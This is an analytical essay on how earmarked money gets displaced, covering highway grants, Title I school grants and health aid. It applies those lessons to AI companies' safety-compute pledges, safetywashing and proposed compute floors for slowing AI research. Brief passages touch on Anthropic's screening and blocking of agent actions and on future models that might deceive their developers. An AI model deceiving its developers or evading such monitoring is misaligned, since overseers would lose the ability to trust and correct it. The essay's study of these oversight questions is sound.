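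In *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (2002), Knight therefore looked for differences in grants that were unrelated to how much a state wanted roads. He used the political power of each state's members of Congress, measured by factors such as their seats on transport committees and their years in office. He found that each extra dollar of highway grants between 1983 and 1997 displaced 88 cents of the state's own spending. The 95 percent confidence interval is very wide, from about 6 cents to $1.70.

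The estimate also depends on the method. Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, reproduced Knight's result and then added a control for each year, which removes the influence of recessions and other events that affect every state at once. Estimated displacement fell to about 46 cents per dollar, and it disappeared when they extended the data to 2018.

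Political power was also a weak predictor of which states got more money. Leduc and Wilson replaced it with the amounts that states receive under fixed formulas, which depend on factors such as the length of their highways a few years earlier. By this measure, a dollar of grants raised highway spending by $1.17. Spending can rise by more than the grant if the grant leads a state to build a road it would not otherwise have built. When the federal government pays 80 percent of the cost, the state adds 25 cents to each federal dollar.

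The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reached a result between these extremes. CBO's *Fiscal Substitution in Spending for Highway Infrastructure* (2021) estimates that state and local governments cut their own highway spending by 26 cents for each dollar of federal formula grants. The likely range is 14 to 38 cents, based on data from 1994 to 2015, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Finds One-Fourth of Federal Highway Funding Increases Offset by State/Local Cuts*. Most earlier estimates lay between 20 and 80 cents, according to a literature review by CBO (2018). Congress's audit agency, the GAO, had estimated in 2004 that states used about half of the increases in highway grants since 1982 to replace their own money.

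An estimate of 88 cents displaced per grant dollar now looks much too high for highway grants in general. Roughly 25 to 50 cents is easier to defend, though Leduc and Wilson's results are also consistent with no displacement in recent decades.

### School grants over three years

The federal programme Title I gives money to school districts according to how many poor children live there. Until the late 1990s, its formula used census counts of poor children, which were updated only once every ten years. When the 1990 counts replaced those from 1980, some districts' grants jumped and others' fell, although poverty had been changing gradually. Gordon used these sudden changes to separate the effect of the grants from the effect of poverty in about 7,000 districts.

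After one year, a district that received an extra dollar of Title I money had 98 cents more in total revenue. After two years it had 54 cents more, and after three years 4 cents less. The offset came from local governments, which by the third year contributed $1.21 less for each extra dollar of Title I. State funding did not fall.

The estimate for total revenue after three years is imprecise, and displacement could have been as low as 12 cents. Gordon warns against reading much into the exact numbers. But the fall in local revenue is large compared with its margin of error, so local governments fairly clearly took back a good part of the money.

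The first year of data alone would have shown a strong flypaper effect. Districts initially spent the new money on things like smaller classes and more classroom aides, and local budgets took longer to adjust. Other studies that measure only the first year after a grant may therefore overstate the effect.

The Title I grants that Congress created in 1965 were often large for the districts that received them. *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) found that each dollar of Title I money raised school spending by 50 cents in the average Southern district. The increase was larger in districts that had less room to offset the grant by cutting local taxes. This fits the example of the budget of 100, since a recipient can't withdraw money that it isn't spending.

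Displacement can also mislead people who evaluate the programme. Many evaluations found that pupils in Title I made no relative progress. Gordon points out that many of these pupils may have received few extra lessons, because the grant had paid for services that the district would have provided anyway. The evaluations therefore don't necessarily show that classroom aides and small-group lessons are ineffective.

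### Health aid to poorer countries

Aid donors face the same problem with health ministries. In the best-known analysis, Lu and colleagues (2010) estimated that governments' own health spending fell by at least 43 cents for each extra dollar of health aid they received between 1995 and 2006. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) discusses this estimate.

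Critics doubted the data behind this finding. Some aid never passes through the government's budget, for example when a donor pays foreign advisers directly. Suppose a government spends 100 of its own money on health, and a donor gives 10, of which 6 goes into the health budget and 4 to advisers. The budget then shows 106. A researcher who subtracts the full 10 will conclude that the government contributed only 96 and that each dollar of aid displaced 40 cents of government spending, although the government cut nothing.

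In *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (2013), Van de Sijpe separated aid that appears in government budgets from aid that doesn't. He found that technical cooperation, which is mostly off the budget and makes up the largest part of education and health aid, displaced at most a little public spending. Members of the group that produced the original estimate stood by their conclusion in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013). They called the evidence for displacement compelling but agreed that measuring it fully will take more data and better methods.

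Later evidence fits both positions. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, a study of low- and middle-income countries, again links health aid that goes through the budget to lower government health spending. So donors can probably reduce displacement by paying for services directly, but the government then has less say in how its health system works.

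Research from the 1990s had already suggested that displacement varies widely across countries and sectors. Aid seemed fully fungible in the Dominican Republic, partly fungible in Sri Lanka and not fungible in Indonesia. It also seemed more fungible in agriculture, education and health than in transport and communication, possibly because poor countries spend little of their own money on big transport projects and so have little to withdraw.

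Some donors require the government to contribute as well. An interviewee in *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* describes a donor that asks the government to contribute at least 25 percent of what the donor provides. Officials in Senegal disagreed about whether aid still displaced government money. A requirement like this doesn't settle the question, because the government can meet it with money it was already spending on health.

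Displaced health money isn't necessarily wasted. A review, *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, reports that the few studies on this question found no effect of fungibility on people's health. A government that moves its own money from clinics to clean water may do just as much good.

### Why the estimates differ

| Earmarked money | Source | Period or data | Displaced per dollar |
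|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery profits for schools | Evans and Zhang | States with lotteries | 30 to 50 cents |
| Health aid to governments | Lu and colleagues, cited by Batniji and Bendavid | 1995–2006 | At least 43 cents |
| Technical cooperation in health and education | Van de Sijpe | Aid-receiving countries | Little at most |
| Highway grants | Knight | 1983–1997 | 88 cents |
| Highway grants, with yearly controls | Leduc and Wilson | 1983–1997 | About 46 cents |
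| Highway grants, longer data | Leduc and Wilson | 1983–2018 | None |
| Highway grants for construction | CBO | 1994–2015 | 26 cents |
| New Title I grants in the South | Cascio and colleagues | After 1965 | 50 cents |
| Changes in Title I grants | Gordon | 1992–1995 | 2 cents after one year, 46 after two, 104 after three |

Some of these differences are real. Recipients can offset a grant more easily when it is small relative to their own spending and when they have time to adjust. Grants also come with different rules, and some recipients need cash more than others. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that states that balanced their budgets replaced more of their own highway money than states with large deficits did.

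Other differences come from the measurements. Knight looked at all highway spending by state governments, while CBO counted only capital projects but included local governments. CBO also used the amount of federal money made available to each state, because the amount paid out depends partly on how quickly the state builds. Where grants follow demand, as with the Big Dig, a simple comparison understates displacement.

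The table therefore can't supply a displacement rate for a new earmark, but it does show that both extremes are poor starting assumptions. Governments usually did not treat all money alike, at least in the short run, and an earmarked dollar usually did not raise spending on its purpose by a full dollar.

### Maintenance of effort

One defence is to forbid recipients to cut their own spending, which American law calls maintenance of effort. Under the Title I rule that Gordon describes, a district's combined state and local revenue had to stay at or above 90 percent of the previous year's level, either in total or per pupil, as the district chose. If the district fell short, the state had to reduce the district's grant in proportion.

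This rule is easy to check, because both figures are in the accounts, but it did almost nothing to prevent displacement. Title I provided about 2 percent of spending in the average district, and not quite 10 percent even in the few that relied on it most. A district that raises $5,000 per pupil from state and local sources and gets a new grant of $100 can offset the whole grant by cutting that revenue by 2 percent, and the rule allows a cut of 10 percent. A district could even cut 10 percent every year, because each year's revenue becomes the next year's baseline. After five years its revenue would be down to 59 percent of the starting level without breaking the rule.

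The penalty was also weak, because a district that cut its own revenue by 15 percent would lose at most about 15 percent of an already small grant.

Requiring 100 percent of last year's level would stop these cuts, but it would not prevent displacement in a growing budget. Suppose the organisation's budget grows from 100 to 150, and without a gift it would raise its safety spending from 10 to 15. A donor gives 5 and requires it to keep spending at least 10 of its own. With 155 in total, the organisation wants to spend 15.5 on safety, so it adds 10.5 of its own to the donor's 5. It has obeyed the rule, but the gift has raised safety spending only from 15 to 15.5. Last year's level gives less protection the faster a budget grows, and AI developers' compute budgets are growing fast.

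Congress used a better baseline in its 2009 stimulus law, which required states to maintain the highway spending they had *planned* or risk losing federal aid later. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, CBO found that states responded to the law's highway grants by spending more of their own money on highway construction than they otherwise would have, and that the requirement may have contributed. Leduc and Wilson had earlier found that each dollar of the grants led to roughly two dollars of highway spending between 2009 and 2011.

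Those years were unusual, with a deep recession and a sudden, temporary flow of federal money, so the rule may explain only part of the result. The rule was also based on plans that states had little time to change. States that expected such a rule every year would have a reason to plan lower spending.

A rule that protects one part of a budget may also push cuts into another. Lee (2026), in *Supplanting or Supplementing?*, looked for this in school districts between 2008 and 2017. Districts qualify for an additional Title I grant when at least 15 percent of their children count as poor, so Lee compared those just above and just below that line. Districts above it showed no clear fall in revenue for daily operations, but they spent 6 to 7 percent less on buildings and other capital projects, which maintenance-of-effort rules mostly don't cover.

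Lee's explanation is that state rules now protect operating budgets, so districts adjust where oversight is weaker. This is plausible, but the numbers don't fit ordinary displacement. Districts just past the cutoff received only $7.90 more Title I money per pupil, while their capital spending was about $85 per pupil lower. The results also can't rule out displacement in operating budgets. The margin of error for local revenue ran from $141 less per pupil to $227 more, so a cut of $7.90 would have been too small to detect.

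### Supplement, not supplant

Title I also requires districts to use federal money to "supplement, not supplant" their own. This rule comes closer to addressing the donor's concern, whether the money paid for something that would not have happened otherwise. But auditors can't observe what a district would have done without the grant, so they need some other test.

Early abuses were easy to recognise. In 1970 a complaint accused the Bernalillo school district in New Mexico of spending Title I money on arts and crafts, on the theory that these would improve pupils' "small muscle" coordination. Gordon writes that complaints like this led Congress to add enforcement rules.

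For many years, auditors presumed that a district had broken the rule if it used Title I money for something another law already required, something it had paid for itself the year before, or a service it gave other pupils with its own money. Since a 2015 reform, a district has instead had to show that its method of dividing state and local money among schools does not depend on which of them receive Title I money.

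The older test looked at individual purchases. A district could pass it by spending the grant on a new reading programme, even if it then cut other spending or collected less in local taxes. If the district had been about to start the programme anyway, the auditors had no earlier spending to compare it with. Gordon concluded that districts followed the rules as written while offsetting the money, so stricter enforcement of those rules would not have helped.

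Districts can less easily pass the newer test by choosing convenient purchases, but it covers how a district divides its money, not how much it raises. If a district gets an extra $100 per pupil from Title I and cuts local funding equally at all its schools, its method of dividing money is still neutral. Only the maintenance-of-effort rule limits that cut.

Schools can also lose other money when they begin to receive Title I funds. Lee cites two studies of large urban districts in which schools that qualified did not end up with significantly more to spend per pupil, partly because the districts moved other funds for disadvantaged pupils to schools that had not qualified. The pupils at those schools may have needed the money just as much, but the federal grant had in effect gone to schools that Congress had not chosen.

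Sometimes a district already spends less on its poor schools before a grant arrives. Roza, Miller and Hill (2005) argue in *How Title I Funds Fit into District Allocation Patterns* that Title I money should not have to fill holes created by districts' own budgeting. If a district spends $4,500 per pupil at a poor school and $5,000 at a richer one, a grant of $500 per pupil only brings the poor school level with the richer one. The district hasn't cut its own spending in response to the grant, so a comparison with last year's spending would not reveal the problem.

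## Voluntary safety pledges and the problem of defining safety work

AI companies that promised compute for safety research have mostly answered to their own staff and the press, rather than to auditors as school districts do when they take federal money. The wording of a promise can also leave unclear how much compute the company must provide. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had both problems.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

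On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who headed its work on alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

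The words "to date" limited OpenAI's pledge to a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so buying more chips later would not increase the amount. A South China Morning Post headline omitted this limit and described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and set aside 20 of them permanently. If its total doubled every six months, it would have 1,600 units after two years, and the 20 units would be 1.25 percent of them. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, which is how fast Anthropic's spending on compute has grown, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's own compute grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates, so its pledge would have shrunk a little more slowly:

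| Date | Total, doubling every six months | Share of 20 units | Total, tripling every year | Share of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 20% |
| July 2024 | 400 | 5% | 300 | 6.7% |
| July 2025 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 900 | 2.2% |
| July 2026 | 6,400 | 0.3% | 2,700 | 0.7% |
| July 2027 | 25,600 | 0.08% | 8,100 | 0.25% |

The pledge also didn't explain how OpenAI would spread the 20 percent over four years. A source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

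If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, 20 percent each year would be about 1.1 percent of all the compute it used over the four years. The other two readings would give less than 0.3 percent. It would be easiest for OpenAI to leave most of the pledged compute to the fourth year, when the remaining amount would be less than half a percent of that year's compute.

Compute that arrives late is probably also less useful for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between research and customers. Under the paper's main assumptions, safety research does more good early, because what researchers learn then reduces the risk of everything that follows.

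### The end of the team

In May 2024 about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised compute. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

By their account, the team received part of OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and had no reserve of its own. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

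The team therefore had to compete for chips like any other team, and it soon lost its strongest advocate, Sutskever. He voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned after the staff revolted, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of the sources said getting compute became harder after this, though another said the problem had existed from the start.

Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, and moved its remaining members to other work.

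OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based on rigorous testing of models in development, with "harmony of safety and capabilities".

Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then depends on how one reads it. On the most lenient reading, OpenAI had until July 2027 to provide most of the compute. It could also count work outside the team, because in the announcement it promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the new team there as its chief bet in basic research on the problem, and it closed that team within a year.

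OpenAI had also written that the team's work would be in addition to its existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT. Even if the team had received everything it was promised, outsiders could not have checked this claim without knowing how much OpenAI would otherwise have spent on safety. Auditors of school grants face the same problem.

### A third of research budgets

In 2024 a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, called for a much larger commitment in their article *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. As Gan notes, they wanted at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share would grow with the budget, unlike OpenAI's fixed amount.

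It would also have counted more kinds of work. OpenAI's pledge was for research on controlling superintelligent systems, and its announcement listed misuse, disinformation and bias as separate concerns. Work on any of these could plausibly count as research on safety and ethical use.

A budget also includes salaries. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research, of which $70 million pays for compute and $30 million for staff. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute and 20 percent of the staff spending, it receives $10.2 million, or about a tenth of the budget. To bring safety to a third of the budget without hiring anyone, the company would have to raise safety's share of the compute to 39 percent. It could also raise safety's share of the budget by paying its safety researchers more, which would not necessarily produce any more research.

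### Work that serves both ends

Any such target requires someone to decide what counts as safety work. That is difficult because much of it also makes models more capable.

Training on human feedback shows why safety work is hard to define. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI named it as one of its current techniques for alignment. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. They tend to prefer answers that are harmless, correct and useful. A single training run can therefore teach a model both to refuse to help build a weapon and to write better code, and there is no obvious way to divide its FLOP between the two.

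Interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, has a similar double use. Developers might use it to discover that a model is concealing something from them, or to learn why the model makes mistakes in arithmetic.

Even monitoring can speed up capability research. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research platform at any one time. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The screening protects Anthropic from its agents' mistakes, but it probably also makes Anthropic willing to let them do more of the work on its next model.

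Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research: 6 on work that helps only safety, 74 on work that helps only capability, and 20 on work that helps both. If a government sets a floor of 20 percent for safety and counts mixed work toward it, the company is already at 26 percent and doesn't need to change anything. If the government excludes mixed work, the company has to move another 14 units to work that helps only safety.

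This gives the company a strong reason to relabel its work, which means counting it under a favoured heading without changing it. The company can do this without lying, because a manager can truthfully describe a project on human feedback as either safety research or product development.

Several researchers who want to limit capability research would count work that helps both safety and capability as capability work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give and warn that companies can misclassify work without explicit deception.

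Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise think it is better to count a harmless project as capability research than to miss one that speeds up AI progress. They point out that the simplest robust definition would cover everything an AI company does. They don't recommend it, partly because it would stop companies from using their remaining compute to improve safety.

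Any strict definition of safety work has a milder version of this problem. If human-feedback training counts towards a limit on capability compute, a company has to fit both that and the training of its next model into the same allowance. It may then do less human-feedback training, even where more would have made the model safer.

Gan estimates how much it matters to know whether safety work also advances capability, which is called spillover. In the model, a regulator must choose a fixed division of compute before learning which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In the ten without spillover, the chosen rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because customers lose less when compute goes to safety work and an informed regulator would therefore require more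 of it. These figures come from one version of the model, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe without intervention, so the comparison between the two cases is more useful than the exact numbers.

### Safetywashing

A government could measure whether models become safer instead of deciding which projects count as safety work. But this works only if the tests measure something other than general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, examined whether they do.

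Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on its results on ordinary benchmarks, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. On many safety benchmarks, results closely followed capability and also rose with training compute. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher safety score and present the increase as the result of safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On other safety benchmarks, results did not rise with capability, and on some the more capable models did worse.

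One remedy would be to credit safety research only with improvements that general capability does not predict. If models of a certain capability usually score 70 on a safety test and a new one scores 72, the developer's safety research gets credit for 2 points. But this could give too little credit. If every developer already uses a good safety technique, its benefit is part of the 70, and nobody gets credit for it.

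A safety score that rises with capability can also reflect a real improvement in safety. People want models that follow instructions and tell the truth, and making a model more truthful makes it safer even if it also sells more subscriptions. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless the cars were safe and performed well. It would be odd to exclude work from a safety budget just because customers like the result.

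This is a good reply if the government only wants safer models. If it also wants to slow capability research, the gain in capability still works against that aim. Either way, a company already has a commercial reason to do safety work that customers want, so an earmark adds more when it funds work they would not pay for. For example, OpenAI's 2023 plan included deliberately training misaligned models to check whether its methods could detect them.

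### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an estimate of how much of the company's research compute goes to safety. It also includes figures on how much of the company's research AI does and how well people oversee it. Soni reported that about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety work in one sample week. For research led by AI, the figure was 12 percent. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

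Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it counted compute as capability compute when the work advanced safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen's definition is stricter, because even a small gain in capability would move a project out of the safety category. The safety share for the same week could be lower under their rule, and much higher under a rule that counted all mixed work as safety.

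The 6 percent is also a share of research compute, not of all compute. Training, research and internal use made up at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the sample week was typical and this category roughly matches what Anthropic calls research and development, safety work received about 4 percent of all compute spending, or $0.36 billion in that half. Raising that to a third of research compute would have cost another $1.6 billion.

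A single week is a poor basis for such a calculation, because safety's share depends on what else the company is doing. If safety work uses 6 units every week and total research compute falls from 100 units to 60 when a large training run ends, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent without any change in the safety work.

Measuring safety work by compute also leaves out part of the effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic warned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements. If OpenAI or Google published a figure of 10 percent, nobody could tell whether that company did more safety research than Anthropic or used a looser definition.

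Anthropic made this estimate itself. It plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these, which would make the figures more credible. Publishing the share regularly would also be more useful than publishing it once, because outsiders could see whether it falls when a big training run starts or a competitor releases a better model.

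Outsiders have tried to measure safety's share of research without access to internal records. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collects the titles and dates of the companies' publications, has a Google model estimate whether each is about safety, and tracks each company's share over time. This method may overstate the share, because a company may publish its safety research and keep its best training methods secret. Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because the figures for Google DeepMind come from an index of papers, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from what each company chooses to put on the front page of its website.

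### Cheaper compute in a race

More compute may not lead to more safety research. A company with more compute could expand its safety research without giving anything up, but its competitors would have more compute too. Jensen and colleagues model a race to build the best AI system, in which each company must divide the compute it buys between performance and safety.

A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all the companies. A disaster costs every company something, so each has some reason to invest in safety, but whatever it spends on safety doesn't help it win. Two formulas describe what the compute achieves:

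p = B × P^β

s = A × S^α × p^(−θ)

Here P is the compute a company spends on performance, and S is the compute it spends on safety. p is the performance it achieves, and s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. If s is 4, the odds are 4 to 1, which is an 80 percent chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive the company is. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ sets how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance increases.

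If two identical companies compete, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when θ is above it. Doubling both uses of compute shows why. Safety research multiplies s by 2^α, but the higher performance multiplies it by 2^(−θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the results are:

| θ | Effect of doubling both uses on s | Chance of no disaster, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
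| 0.5 | 1.19 times | 83% |
| 1 | No change | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0.84 times | 77% |

In the last row, a company that had divided its compute equally between safety and performance would have to put more than half of its extra compute into safety to keep the risk the same. Competition discourages that, because the other company may put its own extra compute into performance. Making compute more expensive would then reduce the risk, whereas it would increase the risk in the first row.

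The table can also describe work that improves both capability and safety. If making a system more capable also makes it easier to control, θ is negative, and cheaper compute helps safety in this model. Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got larger. This is weak evidence about today's models, and weaker evidence about future ones that might try to deceive their developers.

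If only one company gets cheap compute, however, and the discount is large enough, its competitors can hardly keep up, so it can afford to spend heavily on safety. In the model, this can make the chance of a disaster as small as one likes. A smaller discount can increase the risk, and so can subsidising a company that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals. The result for large discounts assumes that the value of winning is fixed. A company that earned more from every improvement in performance would have a reason to keep racing even when it was far ahead.

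Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, but did not prove them mathematically. The model also includes compute but no researchers, and companies can't enter or leave the race.

A compute subsidy has the same problem as a safety pledge, because the recipient can use the chips for either safety or capabilities work. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a company cheaper compute in return for committing to a certain level of safety. To enforce such a contract, the provider would need a measure of safety that the company could not raise just by training a more capable model.

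## Proposed minimum shares of compute for safety and for customers

A government could make a safety pledge like OpenAI's compulsory and also require companies to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed this combination in August 2026. It responded to an open letter about "pacing", or deliberately slowing, automated AI research. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, according to the Institute for Progress. The AI Futures Project worked out its ideas in about a week and calls them tentative.

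As an example, it suggests that each leading company use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The group is confident that minimums this strict would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to start earlier. Their median forecasts for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030.

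### Why two floors act as a cap

A floor limits capability research only to whatever the floor leaves over. For the company that uses 60 of its 100 units for capability research, 10 for safety research and 30 for customers, the results are very different:

| Rule | Most that capability research can use | Required cut from 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety floor of 25% | 75 units | None |
| Customer floor of 70% | 30 units | 30 units |
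| Both floors | 5 units | 55 units |

With only the safety floor, the company can take the extra 15 units from its customers, leaving them half of what they had. Capability research wouldn't have to shrink until the floor exceeded 40 percent, and by then the customers could have lost all their compute. With only the customer floor, the company has to cut capability research, but it can also cut safety research to zero. With both floors, it can't take compute from customers or safety research to protect capability research.

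Two minimum shares also deal with the main weakness of a cap on training, which is that a company can move its chips to internal inference and use the models there for research. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, only inference for outside customers counts towards the 70 percent, so internal inference has to share the remaining 5 percent with training and experiments.

Buying more chips wouldn't help the company much at first, because both floors are shares of its total compute. To keep using 60 units for capability research, it would need 1,200 units in total, of which 840 would have to serve customers. But if its compute doubled every six months, it would reach 1,200 units in less than two years. The government would then have to raise the floors to keep capability research from growing further. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the companies' most capable models,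 including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares based on the results.

The same percentages would burden some companies much more than others. Anthropic would have to at least double the share of its compute that serves customers and free users, which was at most 34 percent in the first half of 2026. A company that only did research would have to find customers or leave most of its chips idle.

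### Data prepared in advance and data from customers

If the government raised the minimum share of compute for customers to 100 percent, companies would have to stop capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a temporary pause because it is simple to enforce, but names two weaknesses. Companies could generate training data in advance and use it once the pause ended. Their staff could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, since that takes human effort as well as compute.

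The government could reduce the first problem by giving little notice. The 70 and 25 percent floors would also make stored data less useful, because they would leave the company only 5 percent of its compute to train on it. Better efficiency is harder to prevent and would let a company run more AI researchers within that 5 percent.

Serving customers can help capability research too. An outside firm could buy access to a company's model, use it to generate and grade training data, and sell the data back to the company. The compute would count as customer use even though it had produced material for the next model. The company could also train on its records of ordinary customers' questions and the model's answers.

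The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside, or to train on customer data or any other data retained while serving customers. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that companies followed these rules and that the compute reported as customer use really served customers. The group thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

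These bans would need definitions of their own. DeepSeek found text from OpenAI's models in ordinary web pages, so a company may buy AI-generated text without intending to. The bans would still stop the most valuable kind of purchase, a large set of problems and graded answers made for training, because such a deal leaves contracts and payments that auditors can find.

### Publication in place of a definition

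The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two, because the company knows far more about the work. It therefore wants auditors to check whether a company has published the research it counts towards the minimum share for safety. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

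The argument for requiring publication depends on competition between companies. Suppose a company uses 10 units of its safety compute to find a better training method. Keeping the method secret would give it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish, they can use the method without using any of their own compute to find it. The company would do better to use the 10 units for safety research, which would at least give it safer models. Publication also lets outsiders notice if a company passes off a capability project as safety work.

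This weakens the incentive to relabel, but publication can also spread capability. If a safety project produces a better training method, every developer gets it, including developers in China whom the floors don't cover. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent for safety would advance capability as much as an extra 5 percent for capability research, so a fifth of the safety compute would in effect go to capability.

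Publication can also make safety research less useful. A company won't want to publish the code behind its best model, so its safety researchers may have to work with older models and methods. They could then miss problems that occur only in the newest ones, where a failure would probably do the most harm.

The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, if regulators had approved this in advance. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more in individual cases. The auditors would see everything and make sure that any advance in capability was published. Each exception makes the safety work more relevant but gives auditors more to judge, and they would again have to recognise advances in capability.

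Because nobody knows the right balance, the group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability. The government could raise the minimum to 25 percent once the rules seemed to produce safety research without much capability research.

The group's alternative is for companies to keep their safety research private. Auditors would then have to confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much it could improve the company's leading models. This would keep the work useful, but it would bring back the problem of defining safety research, which publication was meant to avoid.

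### How much a smaller share slows research

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to estimate the effect of a cut in capability research. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The company initially gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. With that division, the period lasts 18 months.

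The pace of capability research is

pace = φ × √(x × K)

Here K is the company's total compute and x is the share used for capability research. The productivity of the company's current AI model as a researcher is φ, which rises tenfold over the period. If the company halves x, the pace falls to √0.5, or 71 percent, of what it was. The earlier production function gives the same result at an elasticity of 1 if labour doesn't change.

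Halving the share of compute for capability research would delay 18 months of work by about 4.1 months. Research speed is assumed to be proportional to the square root of compute, so half the share gives 71 percent of the old pace. If the company's compute stayed constant, the work would take about 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5. The delay is shorter because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the company does the later work with more chips. The square root of compute then doubles every twelve months, and the research done in t months is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed the company reaches 1.83 on this scale after 18 months. With half the share it has to reach 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, which takes 22.1 months.

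The formula gives a much longer delay for the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. Cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute initially lowers the pace to 32 percent of its previous level and delays the end by about 15 months. If the safety work advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research would, the delay is about 10 months, roughly a third shorter.

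A fixed minimum share slows research least at the later levels of capability. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of compute it uses for research moves at 71 percent of full speed at the first level and 90 percent at the last. The AI Futures Project uses a different model and sees the same weakness in the minimum shares it proposes. It would rather gain time late, when the risks are greater and more capable models can help with safety research.

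A delay of 10 to 15 months is also long compared with the American lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers 6 to 7 months behind, or 13 to 14 months if they couldn't follow American developers so closely. It predicts that limits on American companies' compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. By either estimate, the United States would probably lose its lead if it kept the strictest version of the floors for the whole period, unless China slowed down too.

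### Who gives up the compute

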